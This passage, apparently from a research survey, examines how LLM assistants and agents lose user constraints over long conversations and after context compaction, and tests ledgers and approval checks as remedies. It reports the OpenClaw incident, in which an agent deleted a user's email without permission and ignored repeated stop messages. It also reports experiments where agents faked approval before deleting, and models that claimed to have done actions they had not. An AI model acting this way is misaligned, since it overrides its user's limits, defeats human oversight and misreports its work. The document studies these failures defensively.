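An older experiment comes closer to isolating this effect. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and revealed at most one per turn. In one arithmetic problem, for example, the user first asks how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight, and later says how many snowballs he wants and how fast they melt. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was 39% lower on average than with the original instruction. When the models got all the pieces at once, as a list, they kept 95% of their original performance, so the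 rewording doesn't explain the drop.

Most of this decline is not commitment drift, because the models tend to answer too soon and guess wrongly at facts the user hasn't given yet, which breaks no commitment. The failure becomes relevant when the user supplies the missing fact and the model still builds on its earlier guess.

In one variant, the user ended the conversation by restating every piece in a single message, so the latest message contained the same information as the list version. GPT-4o still scored only 77%, compared with 91% for the list alone, and GPT-4o-mini scored 67%, compared with 84%. Neither distance nor missing information can explain these gaps, so something earlier in the conversation must have lowered the scores, most likely the models' own wrong answers. Laban and Hayashi found that models rely too heavily on their previous attempts, and that their answers become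 bloated as they revise them.

The paper attributes the lower performance mainly to unreliability rather than lost ability. The researchers ran each conversation ten times and compared the best and worst results:

$$\text{aptitude} = P_{90}, \qquad \text{unreliability} = P_{90} - P_{10}$$

Here $P_{90}$ and $P_{10}$ are the 90th and 10th percentiles of the ten scores. Giving the instructions gradually instead of all at once lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. Part of this contrast comes from how the measures work. Four of the six tasks are scored as pass or fail. If a model goes from ten passes to six, its 90th percentile stays at 100 while its 10th percentile drops to 0. The whole decline then counts as unreliability, even though the model has become worse at the task.

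*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rejects unreliability as the root cause and attributes the problem to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean. Whatever the cause, training can reduce the loss in performance. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models to respond to an instruction given gradually over a conversation as they would if they received it all at once. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters then reached 92 to 100% of their single-message performance. The models evidently could solve these tasks but had been failing to do so in conversation.

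### Constraints that are hard to meet

Some failures occur because following a rule takes more than remembering it. In Zhu and Yuan's six-model test, the models restated every numerical constraint correctly at turn 50 but followed only 79% of them. All five failures involved counting something in the reply. For example, one rule in the benchmark requires each answer to end with its exact word count, and a model that remembers the rule can still miscount.

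In the main test, models did best on facts they had to remember and worst on logical rules. The paper's text gives averages of 93.7% and 88.6%, but one of its tables gives 95.4% and 83.5%. The averages in the text fit the models' overall scores better. Both sets of figures suggest that applying a rule is harder than repeating a fact, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

Zhu and Yuan report that models could restate the constraint in 70 of 79 failures, or 89%. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced 47 of the failures, and without it the share was still 84%. These figures probably overstate how often a model broke a constraint it could restate, because a reply could also fail by answering the user's request badly. In a smaller check that scored constraint-following and answer quality separately, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus followed the constraint in all 30 replies, but 8 of them still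 failed.

The restatements were less reliable than in DriftBench. In the smaller check, Claude Sonnet 4.6 restated the rule in only 1 of 10 cases but followed it in 6, and in one published example it refused to reveal the rule. A model that fails to recite a constraint may therefore not have forgotten it.

Models also have difficulty meeting several constraints at once, as the single-message experiments by Vasileva and others showed. The evidence from these conversation benchmarks is weaker. In AdaPlanBench, success fell as Liu and colleagues raised the average number of constraints from about 21 to 80, but the extra constraints also ruled out more of the possible solutions. Kruthof found that briefs with more constraints did not produce more drift, though each brief had only five to eight. Zhu and Yuan tested two constraints at a time and found a pass rate of 76.5%, but Gemini failed all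 five of its tests, while the other six models passed 26 of 29.

### What reminders do

A reminder should fix the problem if the model is merely overlooking a constraint. It should help less if the model is responding to a newer request, copying its own mistakes or struggling with the task. In practice, the benefit varies widely between models.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, report that reminders work and that drift levels off by itself. They measured how far a model's predictions for the next words differed from those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference:

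$$D_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, p_t)$$

In this formula, $q_t$ and $p_t$ are the probabilities that the tested model and GPT-4.1 assign to possible next words in turn $t$. A value of zero means that the two sets of probabilities are identical. In simulated shopping and airline conversations, restating the user's goal at turns 4 and 7 reduced the average difference by 6 to 12% for three small or older models. A judge's ratings of how well the replies fitted the goal rose from about 2.8 to 3.4 out of 5.

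These results are only indirect evidence about whether models keep constraints, because the tested models played the customer, not the assistant, and a model can differ from GPT-4.1 without breaking any rule. Dongre and colleagues also describe a case in which Llama 3.1 8B exceeds a word limit and returns to it after a reminder. This case seems to be an illustration rather than a transcript, because one of the model's supposed bullet points about photosynthesis reads "Reminder restores concise academic style and structure."

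The claim that drift levels off rests partly on a line fitted to the change from one turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$$

A negative slope $b$ is meant to show that something pulls the model back towards the reference. For Llama 3.1 70B the slope was about −1, which random variation around a constant level would also produce. The data are consistent with drift not continuing to grow over eight or so turns, but they don't show that a force corrects it. In the same fit, reminders slightly raised the level at which this model's drift settled, from 14.8 to 15.7.

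DriftBench measures constraints more directly. Its checkpoints, which have the model go back over the brief, had mixed effects. They lowered the "knows but violates" rate from 55% to 36% for Qwen3-235B and, with GPT-5.4 as the judge, from 99% to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rate barely changed for Llama-3.3-70B or Gemini Flash-Lite, and stayed at 25% for Gemini Pro. Kruthof also tried having another model name the broken constraints after each turn. This clearly reduced the rate only for Flash-Lite, by 26 points, so the models that respond to a general reminder are evidently not always the ones that respond to specific criticism.

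Repeating information in every turn helps somewhat more consistently. When Laban and Hayashi had the user repeat all earlier information each turn, GPT-4o's score rose from 59% to 65% and GPT-4o-mini's from 50% to 62%. Both models still scored far lower than they did when given complete instructions.

In AdaPlanBench, listing the constraints for models prevented some violations but did little to improve most models' success rates. Across the ten models tested, plans repeated a violation of an already disclosed constraint about 0.8 times per task. When Liu and colleagues gave four models a list of every disclosed constraint in each turn, the share of plans that met all the constraints typically rose by 5 to 15%, so some violations came from models losing track of the constraints. But for three of the four models, the share of plans that were also good enough to succeed rose by less than 3%.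 Kawada's ledger had a similarly small effect on puzzle accuracy.

Zhu and Yuan found that a reminder alone raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass rate at turn 12 from 54% to 66%. The rate rose to 78% when they restated the constraint in a form that software can test, checked each reply and allowed up to two retries. Some of that improvement may come from the extra attempts, as with Kawada's repair step.

An outdated list can also do harm. Zhu and Yuan tested 35 cases in which the user had cancelled or changed a rule. Given only the conversation, the models wrongly followed the old rule in one case. They followed it in 26 cases when the prompt included an outdated list, and in none when the list was corrected.

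## What happens to commitments when an agent summarises its history?

In most of the failures described so far, the constraint was still in the model's context window. Agents that work for hours regularly replace their history with a summary, and the model can no longer see any constraint that the summary omits. The user hasn't released the agent from that constraint, so breaking it is still commitment drift. Summaries often omit rules about how to do a task, and ordinary agent benchmarks rarely detect the loss.

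### How compaction works

Every message, search result and file that an agent reads adds to its history, so a long job eventually fills the context window. *Compaction* replaces the history with a shorter summary so that the work can continue. AWS's *Compaction*, a guide for developers, and Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe much the same steps:

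1. The software counts the tokens in the conversation and finds that they exceed a set limit.
2. It asks a model, usually the one doing the work, to summarise the conversation.
3. It starts a fresh context with the summary in place of the older messages. The system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, normally stays.
4. The agent continues from the summary.

The limit that triggers compaction is usually 90 to 95% of the context window, but some developers set it much lower. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites advice from Anthropic to compact after as few as 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some kinds of work. Developers can also keep the last few turns word for word or write their own summary prompt, according to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*.

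Suppose the travel assistant has spent forty turns comparing fares. Its summary might read: "User wants to fly from Berlin to Lisbon between Friday and Monday. Cheapest fare found: Sunday, 9:40. Next step: book the cheapest flight." Every sentence is accurate, and the assistant can keep working from the summary. But the summary omits the ban on Sunday flights and gives no sign that there was one.

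Rules tend to disappear when an agent summarises its history. Salle and colleagues suspect this happens because the model writes down what it needs for the next step, and it can continue without a prohibition but not without its goal. The model also has to guess what later steps will require. In the coding and web-browsing runs that Chen and colleagues examined for *Slipstream*, about 90% of compaction failures were omissions. Others changed the task. One agent had to remove calls to a function from `a.py` and leave those in `b.py` alone, but its summary described the task as removing the function everywhere, and the agent did so.

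### The OpenClaw incident

The best-known case involves OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer. On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, wrote on X that an OpenClaw agent had deleted her email without permission. Goldman (2026) covered the incident the same day in the *Fortune* article *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*.

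According to the statement reproduced in Willison (2026), Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but in the real inbox the agent started deleting emails. A screenshot shows Yue writing "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" within three minutes, while the agent kept running commands. Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. Goldman wrote that the agent deleted the entire inbox. In a later message, quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent mentioned trashing or archiving hundreds of emails.

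The instruction and the ignored messages are well documented, but the cause is Yue's inference. She wrote that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) gives this explanation only as Yue's account. None of these reports includes the summary, so they can't confirm that the instruction was missing from it.

Leftover "be proactive" instructions may also have contributed. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had removed every one she could find in the agent's files, but told a commenter that she might have missed something. When Yue asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it". This seems to contradict the compaction theory, but it is weak evidence because her question had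 just repeated the instruction. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored the messages telling it to stop, which Yue sent after it had started deleting emails.

### Recreating the inbox

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether compaction could cause this kind of failure. They gave an agent running gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions but not act until told to. The emails came to about 157,000 tokens, and the software compacted the history once it passed 100,000. It used OpenClaw's summary prompt, which has a section for the user's constraints and preferences.

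The researchers produced 20 summaries this way. They resumed from each one five times, with messages such as "Keep going" that gave no permission to delete anything. The table shows how many of the 100 sessions included at least one deletion.

| Stage | Sessions with a deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 |
| After compaction | 30 |
| After compaction, with the constraint restated | 13 |

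Only 5 of the 20 summaries kept the constraint, so it survived in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted email in 28 of the 75 sessions without the constraint (37%) and in 2 of the 25 with it (8%). In the session that Wang and colleagues print, the summary also changed a request for suggestions into the task of deleting promotional mail and spam.

These results make Yue's explanation plausible but don't prove it. The percentages are less precise than they would be if each of the 100 sessions had its own summary, because there were only 20 different summaries. The agent deleted nothing in 47 of the 75 sessions that had lost the constraint, so an agent that loses a rule doesn't always break it.

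### Which constraints survive

In a broader test, Wang and colleagues inserted *side constraints* into long conversations. A side constraint is a user's instruction, such as "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf", that limits how a task is carried out and still applies in later turns. They used 15 constraints, in histories of about 100,000 tokens from chats, tool-using agents and research agents. GPT-5.4 judged whether each summary still contained the constraint, and a human rater agreed with it in all 50 cases checked.

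On average, 17% of the constraints survived, but the results varied widely. Two methods don't write a summary. One keeps only the last five turns and the other deletes individual words, and both lost practically every constraint. The three open-weight models that wrote summaries kept between 0% and 36% of the constraints, depending on the prompt and the type of history. GPT-5.4-mini, tested on histories of 220,000 tokens, kept 98% in research sessions with the OpenClaw prompt but only 7% in chats.

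The chats were an extreme test because each history joined about 128 separate conversations, and a summary might reasonably leave out a rule from the first conversation as no longer relevant. The research histories came from single sessions, and gpt-oss-120b still kept at most 20% of the constraints there. The researchers also took 126 constraints from real GitHub issues and compacted the coding sessions that had resolved those issues. No method kept more than 29% of these constraints.

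Length and position both mattered. The next table gives the percentage of constraints that gpt-oss-120b kept with the OpenClaw prompt when summarising tool-using sessions.

| Where the user stated the constraint | 50,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| First user message | 59 | 36 |
| Middle | 70 | 57 |
| Last user message | 81 | 80 |

In histories of only 10,000 tokens, survival reached about 90%. Summaries of long histories were hardly longer than summaries of short ones, so more material had to fit into about the same space. Wang and colleagues attribute the effect of position to a constraint's distance from the request for a summary, which comes at the end. A constraint in the last message is close to that request however long the history is, which fits the nearly identical figures in the bottom row.

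Starting a constraint with "This is an important constraint" helped a little, raising survival from 24% to 38% with the OpenClaw prompt. Repeating a constraint also helped, though the benefit levelled off after about 30 repetitions. In the chats, adding a sentence to another summary prompt to ask for every lasting constraint raised survival from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3-30B.

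### Effective retention

A constraint can survive in the summary without affecting what the model does. Wang and colleagues therefore also gave the model a request with two possible responses, only one of which followed the constraint. Even a model that has never seen the constraint will sometimes choose the right response, so they corrected for this:

$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{c_{\text{comp}} - c_{\text{none}}}{c_{\text{ub}} - c_{\text{none}}}$$

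ER is the *effective retention*, and each $c$ is the percentage of responses that followed the constraint. For $c_{\text{comp}}$, the user stated the constraint before compaction, and for $c_{\text{none}}$, the model saw the full history without any constraint. For $c_{\text{ub}}$, the upper bound, the researchers added the constraint after the summary, just before the request.

When gpt-oss-120b summarised tool-using sessions with a prompt from Anthropic's documentation, the three values were 58.5, 46.1 and 98.3:

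$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{58.5 - 46.1}{98.3 - 46.1} = \frac{12.4}{52.2} \approx 24\%$$

After compaction, the model followed the constraint in 58.5% of its responses. It would have followed the constraint in 46.1% without ever seeing it, so compaction preserved about a quarter of the possible benefit of showing it the constraint.

Most of the other three quarters was already lost before compaction. Even with the constraint in the full, uncompacted history, the model chose correctly only 65.1% of the time, which is 36% of the possible benefit. When Qwen3-30B gave the responses, compaction raised compliance from 46% to 60%, perhaps because a rule is easier to notice in a short summary than in 100,000 tokens.

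In a more realistic version, which used six of the constraints, gpt-oss-120b wrote its own replies and called tools. Compaction lowered compliance far more in this version, from 73% of cases with the full history to 32%. When the model had never received the constraint, it complied in 28% of cases.

### Why benchmark scores hide the loss

Stronger models also lose rules. Salle and colleagues ran agents on ProgramBench, which requires them to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. The task sets three rules against cheating: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. The summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist, but on average the first summary omitted about one of the three rules, and the tenth omitted about two. Later summaries build on earlier ones, so a lost rule rarely returns.

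The models differed widely:

| Model | Rules missing per summary (of 3) | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

This difference may explain some of the increase over time. In the runs with the most frequent compaction, GPT-5.3-Codex compacted far more often than Claude Opus 4.6, so it wrote more of the late summaries.

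Task scores barely reflected these losses. Salle and colleagues varied the compaction limit between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens on ProgramBench and two other long benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at every limit, even though lower limits meant many more compactions. But GPT-5.3-Codex's score on PaperBench, a test of reproducing research papers, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 at the lowest limit.

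These benchmarks give the agent one fixed goal and let it save its work in files, so after compaction it can recover most of what it needs by rereading them. But a rule against using the internet exists only in the conversation, and a program that passes its tests gets the same score whether or not the agent followed the rule.

Summaries of real coding sessions lose some kinds of instruction more often than others. In 44 sessions from a public dataset, Salle and colleagues found 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction. The summaries dropped 6% of those describing a feature to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Overall, 81% survived, compared with 17% in the side-constraint test, though neither figure is a general survival rate. One reason for the gap is that more than a third of the constraints in the coding sessions described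 features, which the agent needs to know about to continue.

### Do lost rules lead to violations?

Salle and colleagues could not show that agents break a rule more often when a summary omits it. On ProgramBench, agents broke a rule after 0.6% of the summaries that omitted it and 0.3% of those that kept it. In the real sessions, they broke 29% of the dropped constraints that came up again and 19% of the preserved ones. Both differences could be due to chance. Of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule, 10 did so before any history was summarised, so a summary can't have caused those violations.

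Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found a much stronger effect by ending every test with a request that invited a violation. In one scenario, a policy prohibits emailing anyone outside the company, and the user later asks the agent to send a contract to an outside lawyer. With the policy in view, none of the seven models broke the rules in any run. After compaction, they broke them in 30% of runs, with rates from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When nobody had stated a policy, the figure was 47%.

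A further test showed that omitting the policy from the summary caused the violations. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 60% of runs when its summary omitted the policy and in none when Chen put the policy back into the same summary. The model's good record after ordinary compaction was due to its own summaries. When it worked from DeepSeek's summaries instead, it broke the rules in 53% of runs.

The two studies are compatible because a dropped constraint matters only if the agent later has an occasion to break it. In the real coding sessions, half of the dropped constraints never came up again.

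### Storing the rule and checking the action

If compaction removes a commitment, the software has to keep a copy elsewhere, such as in the system prompt. When Chen put a policy there, compaction caused no additional violations, but it raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the same policy was a user instruction. Yue's instruction was in the main chat, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*.

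Users also add rules as they work, and Wang and colleagues built an extractor to collect them. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, reads each user message together with the assistant's previous reply. If the message contains an instruction meant to last, the model adds a one-sentence version to a register. After each compaction, the software appends the register to the summary. Compaction never rewrites the register, so its entries can't disappear from one summary to the next.

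The extractor kept 90% of the constraints in chats, 94% in tool-using sessions and 95% in research sessions. Compliance in the two-choice test rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The test constraints were fairly easy to recognise, though, because each began with "For the rest of this session". The procedure also has no step for removing constraints the user has withdrawn, so the register can go out of date.

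*Slipstream* checks the summary before the agent starts using it. The agent keeps working from the full history while another process writes the summary. A judge then checks whether the summary lacks anything the agent relied on in those latest steps. This raised task accuracy by up to 8.8 percentage points. But the agent completes only two to four steps on average in that time, so the judge could miss that the summary omits a ban on Sunday flights if the agent doesn't choose a flight until much later.

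Storing a commitment can't prevent violations that happen when the commitment is already in the model's context. In the inbox experiment, the agent deleted email in 13 sessions even though the user had just restated the constraint, which is the same reminder a register would have given. In one session, it wrote something resembling the user's approval and then deleted a message. In another, it issued a confirmation request while already calling the delete tool, and eventually removed eight emails.

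Preventing those deletions requires a check on the action itself. The delete tool in the experiment ran as soon as the agent called it. Software could instead have held each call until the user approved it, whatever the agent had written. If a user adds a rule during the conversation, such as asking to approve deletions first, this check works only if the software has stored the rule.

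## Why is it hard to extract commitments from conversation?

Before software can store a rule, it has to recognise the rule in the conversation and work out what it covers. People leave out details that a formal entry needs, and their later messages can change or cancel what they said before. Human readers struggle with this too. In the standard dataset for the task, researchers changed the labels in 41% of the turns they checked, even though another team had already corrected the labels.

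### Six questions about one sentence

"No flights on Sunday" leaves at least six questions open:

- Does it rule out a flight that leaves on Saturday night and lands on Sunday?
- Does it apply to the return flight?
- Does it apply to a colleague on the same booking?
- Does it rule out a Sunday train?
- Does Sunday begin at midnight in Berlin or in Lisbon?
- Is it a rule, or a preference that a much lower fare could outweigh?

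With two possible answers to each question, the sentence has up to $2^6 = 64$ readings.

The traveller's reason would settle most of these questions, but the sentence doesn't include it. If Sunday is a religious day of rest, the train is ruled out too, and so is the late Saturday flight. If staff at Lisbon airport are on strike that Sunday, a train is fine and so is a return flight a week later, but a flight that lands in Lisbon after midnight is not. If the traveller wants to spend Sunday with family in Berlin, even a flight at noon on Saturday is unsuitable, although all 64 readings allow it.

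The following three formal versions cover only the first two questions. Let $F$ be the set of flights in an itinerary and $o$ the outbound flight. Let $\mathrm{dep}(f)$ and $\mathrm{arr}(f)$ be the days flight $f$ leaves and lands, in each airport's local time.

$$\text{narrow: } \mathrm{dep}(o) \neq \text{Sunday}$$

$$\text{middle: } \forall f \in F:\ \mathrm{dep}(f) \neq \text{Sunday}$$

$$\text{broad: } \forall f \in F:\ \mathrm{dep}(f) \neq \text{Sunday} \,\wedge\, \mathrm{arr}(f) \neq \text{Sunday}$$

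Suppose the assistant proposes leaving Berlin on Saturday at 21:50, landing in Lisbon at 00:30 on Sunday, and flying back on the following Sunday afternoon. The three versions give three different results:

| Flight | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound, Saturday 21:50 to Sunday 00:30 | allowed | allowed | forbidden |
| Return, Sunday 15:00 to 19:40 | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |

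If the outbound flight left an hour earlier, it would land in Lisbon at 23:30 on Saturday, when it is already Sunday in Berlin. The broad version would then allow the flight by Lisbon time but forbid it by the traveller's home time.

All three versions also treat the ban as a rule. To record a preference, the software would need something like a penalty added to the price of every Sunday flight, but the traveller never said how much avoiding Sunday was worth.

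The assistant doesn't have to settle all of this in advance. An outbound flight at noon on Saturday with a return on Tuesday fits every reading, so the assistant can propose it without asking for clarification. A question is worth asking only when the itinerary the assistant wants to propose fits some readings but not others.

### Constraints left unsaid

Travellers also leave out rules that seem obvious to them, such as ending a holiday in the city where it began. The *ATLAS* travel system has a Constraint Manager that tries to list these unstated rules. It collects constraints from the user's request and from the search results, such as a hotel's minimum stay, and adds others from the model's general knowledge.

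With Gemini-2.5-Pro on 180 single-message trips, 44% of plans met every constraint with this component and 30% without it. The component helped most with requirements such as budget and room type. The share of plans meeting all of these rose from 60% to 74%, while the share meeting all the "commonsense" constraints rose only from 42% to 48%.

Many of the remaining errors involved two of the benchmark's rules, which real travellers may not share: never visit the same restaurant twice, and never combine flights with driving your own car. Once the researchers stated these rules, the share of fully correct plans rose from 44% to 59% for Gemini and from 23% to 33% for Claude Sonnet 4. Failing to guess such a rule doesn't mean that a model has misunderstood the traveller. If it guesses freely, it will record rules the traveller never had.

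People often reveal an unstated rule by objecting to a plan that breaks it. In a version of the test with live web search, the researchers told the system after each plan which constraints it had broken. After two rounds of this feedback, the share of fully correct plans rose from 26% to 84%. Real travellers are unlikely to list every fault so reliably. Once the traveller objects and the assistant agrees, the rule belongs in the ledger. A plan that broke the rule before then isn't commitment drift, because the assistant had not yet accepted the rule.

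### Scope and strength

Researchers in *dialogue state tracking* have worked on extraction for years. *ESAinsTOD* (2026) defines the task as extracting and maintaining a user's constraints as slot-value pairs, such as "train day = Saturday". The standard test, MultiWOZ, contains more than 10,000 written conversations in which one person plays a visitor to a city and another plays the booking assistant. The slots are fixed in advance, so a tracker only has to fill in their values.

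People filled in the form badly at first. *MultiWOZ 2.1* (2019) lists common errors in the original labels, including values that appeared a turn or more late and values that never appeared at all. *MultiWOZ 2.2* (2020) changed the labels for another 17.3% of user messages. The figure of 41% comes from *MultiWOZ 2.4*, for which Ye, Manotumruksa and Yilmaz (2021) went through the validation and test conversations of version 2.1.

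Many of the errors were slips, but some sentences have no single correct label:

- **Strength:** "The hotel does not need to have internet though" could mean that the user wants a hotel without internet or doesn't care either way.
- **Scope:** "I am looking for a hotel with 4 stars" could exclude guest houses, or the user may be using "hotel" for any place to stay.
- **Boundaries:** For "a train leaving after 10:00", version 2.1 recorded 10:15 and version 2.4 records 10:00. Neither value includes the word "after".

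Commitments are hard to extract partly because the form used to record them may not have room for exceptions. A slot for the day of travel, for example, has no obvious place for "any day except Sunday", though CoRenameAgent's Declared Scope did have a separate place for exceptions.

These errors distorted the measured accuracy of the trackers. The usual measure is *joint goal accuracy*, the share of turns in which the whole record is correct:

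$$\mathrm{JGA} = \frac{\text{turns in which every slot is correct}}{\text{all turns}}$$

Eight trackers scored 5 to 17 points higher with the corrected test labels, although the training labels had not changed. The best of them, STAR, rose from 56% to 74%. A more recent system, from *Dynamic Knowledge Fusion for Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking* (2026), scores 58.2% on version 2.1 and 77.3% on version 2.4.

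The tracker that scored 74% filled 98.85% of individual slots correctly, making about one error in every 87. Each record has 30 slots, so if errors were independent, all 30 would be correct in $0.9885^{30}$, or about 71%, of turns.

General-purpose language models can skip the form and act directly on the conversation. Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, examined what goes wrong when they do. In MultiWOZ conversations, Qwen-7B left 687 required constraints out of its database queries. The researchers used the model's internal activity and the probabilities it gave to possible values to sort these omissions:

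| What the measurements showed | Omissions |
|---|---|
| No sign that the model was tracking this kind of constraint | 230 |
| The model tracked it but favoured a wrong value | 38 |
| The model favoured the right value but didn't use it | 197 |
| Unclear | 222 |

At least 197 of these omissions were therefore not extraction errors in the usual sense. A program that used such internal signals to correct the queries raised the share of exactly correct queries from 32% to 62% across five models, but the share of tasks completed rose only from 27% to 37%.

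### Which replies contain a promise

A request becomes a commitment only when the assistant accepts it, and it can also be unclear whether the assistant has done so. Suppose the traveller writes "No flights on Sunday, an aisle seat, and under €200 if possible", and the assistant answers "Sure, let me have a look." The assistant may be accepting all three requests or only saying that it will start the search.

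Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, wrote precise rules for one kind of commitment, the assistant's promise to do something after the current turn, such as "I'll remind you tomorrow." Their rules exclude several kinds of sentence that look similar:

- statements of ability ("I can set reminders")
- suggestions ("you could set a phone alarm")
- descriptions of what the assistant is doing now ("let me check that")
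- polite closings ("feel free to ask anytime")
- text that the assistant drafts for the user, such as an email in which the user promises something

They count offers separately, along with promises that depend on the user's next message.

The researchers used GPT-6.1 Sol to apply these rules automatically and compared its output with 400 human labels. When the model found a promise in a reply, the annotators agreed 94% of the time, but it found only 69% of the replies in which they saw one. It was also less reliable at marking the exact words, with an F1 score of 0.67 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). The annotators agreed with each other almost perfectly on how to classify the replies, so people could apply the rules consistently.

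Questions caused some false alarms. Models with a scheduling tool seemed to make 16% of the relevant promises without calling it. More than half of these were replies that mainly asked for missing information, such as "What time tomorrow would you like me to remind you?" Excluding those replies lowered the figure to 7.6%.

The detector also performs poorly when commitments are defined differently. Tang and colleagues tried it on DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations labelled for commitments, and it found only 20% of the labelled sentences. They expected this because DailyDialog also counts accepting an offer and agreeing to do something within the conversation as commitments. "Understood, no flights on Sunday" is closer to those cases, since it accepts a limit on later replies and doesn't promise a separate action, so a detector built to find reminders could easily leave it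 out of the ledger.

A system that extracts commitments needs to flag some promises as well as record them, because the assistant has no means of keeping them. When four open-weight models with 8 to 14 billion parameters were asked to do something later and had no tools, they made such a promise, or claimed to have done something they hadn't, in 46% of replies. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 4%, although it judged its own replies.

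### Later revisions

An entry that was correct in the first turn can be wrong by the fifth. *Evaluating LLMs on Conversational Text-to-SQL under Chain Ambiguity and Intent Drift* tests for a revision by checking whether the later set of commitments lacks something from the earlier one. It applies this test to database queries written by 12 models. After the user's change, the new query lacked something from the old one in at least 94.9% of conversations, but only about 45 to 55% of the new queries returned the right result. The first figure overstates how well the models handled revisions, because a model that drops the wrong condition also passes. For example, if the user says "Forget the price limit", a model could pass by keeping the price limit and removing a ban on Sunday flights.

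For 10 of the 12 models, the hardest revisions were those that only removed a condition, even though these produce the simplest queries. GPT-5.4 got 42% of them right, compared with 62% of changes to the information a query should return. The researchers conclude that models have trouble working out which commitment the user is withdrawing. Another possible reason is that a query with fewer conditions usually returns more rows, so a mistake elsewhere in the query is more likely to show. In the published example, from a version of the test with ambiguous requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.3-70B both removed the right condition but failed because they had misread a different part of the request earlier.

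*StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) tested whether a model can keep its own record of the rules a user sets and revises. Over four to eight turns, a simulated user added, changed and withdrew rules about the form of the answer, such as a word limit. Before each answer, Llama-3.1-8B had to list the rules in force and the rules the user had withdrawn. Its record was completely correct only 0.3% of the time. The model left out some rules, invented others, and always left the list of withdrawn rules empty, which alone made the record wrong after the first revision. Keeping the record also reduced the share of active rules that the answers followed, from 79% to 59%.

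Training helped a lot with familiar types of rule. One trained version wrote a correct record in 92% of turns when it had seen the types before, but in only 51% when a third of them were new. Writing a correct record also didn't ensure that the model obeyed it. On the familiar types, this version followed 26% of the withdrawn rules tested, up from 11% before training. The rate fell to 4% only after further training that contrasted replies that followed a withdrawn rule with replies that didn't.

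When a user revises a value, the old one may persist because the new one doesn't erase it. Dokme and Heck blocked models' access to the user's mention of either the old or the new value, then measured how much the models' preferences changed. Right after a revision, all eight models relied more on the new mention. Four turns later, four relied more on the old one, and the other four showed no clear difference.

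### Who may release a promise

In a group chat, the software also has to determine whether the person who cancels a promise is entitled to do so. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, call this entitlement *standing*. Under their rule, the person who received the promise has standing, as does anyone authorised by that person or by the operator's policy. Rank alone does not give a manager standing.

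Their experiment used scripted workplace chats. In one, the assistant promises Alice that it will book a room once the agenda is final. Someone then cancels the promise, other messages follow, and finally the agenda is ready. Models made two opposite errors when they had no policy to follow. When the person who received the promise cancelled it directly, Qwen3.5-9B still carried it out in 69% of runs. Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol never did this, but they dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs when a colleague with no authority to cancel it told them to.

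Wei and colleagues then had five models maintain a ledger themselves. Each entry recorded what the assistant had promised, to whom, whether the promise was still open, and who had changed its status. The table gives percentages. The "policy" is a paragraph that explains who may cancel a request, and "fully correct" means the assistant also informed the right people.

| Model | Carried out a released promise: no ledger → ledger | Recorded an invalid release: ledger → ledger and policy | Fully correct: policy → ledger and policy |
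|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 → 6 | 67 → 46 | 44 → 48 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 → 0 | 77 → 1 | 63 → 73 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 53 → 4 | 84 → 14 | 59 → 67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 → 24 | 85 → 68 | 35 → 40 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 → 0 | 42 → 0 | 49 → 83 |

The ledger stopped four of the models from overlooking valid cancellations. But without the policy, they often recorded a colleague's message as a release and then acted on that entry. The rate at which Gemma dropped a promise because of a message from someone without the authority to release it rose from 11% to 55%, after subtracting promises it would have dropped anyway. It is debatable whether all of these were mistakes, since in many teams a colleague's "don't book it" would be enough. The policy removed that doubt, and three of the models then made far fewer invalid entries.

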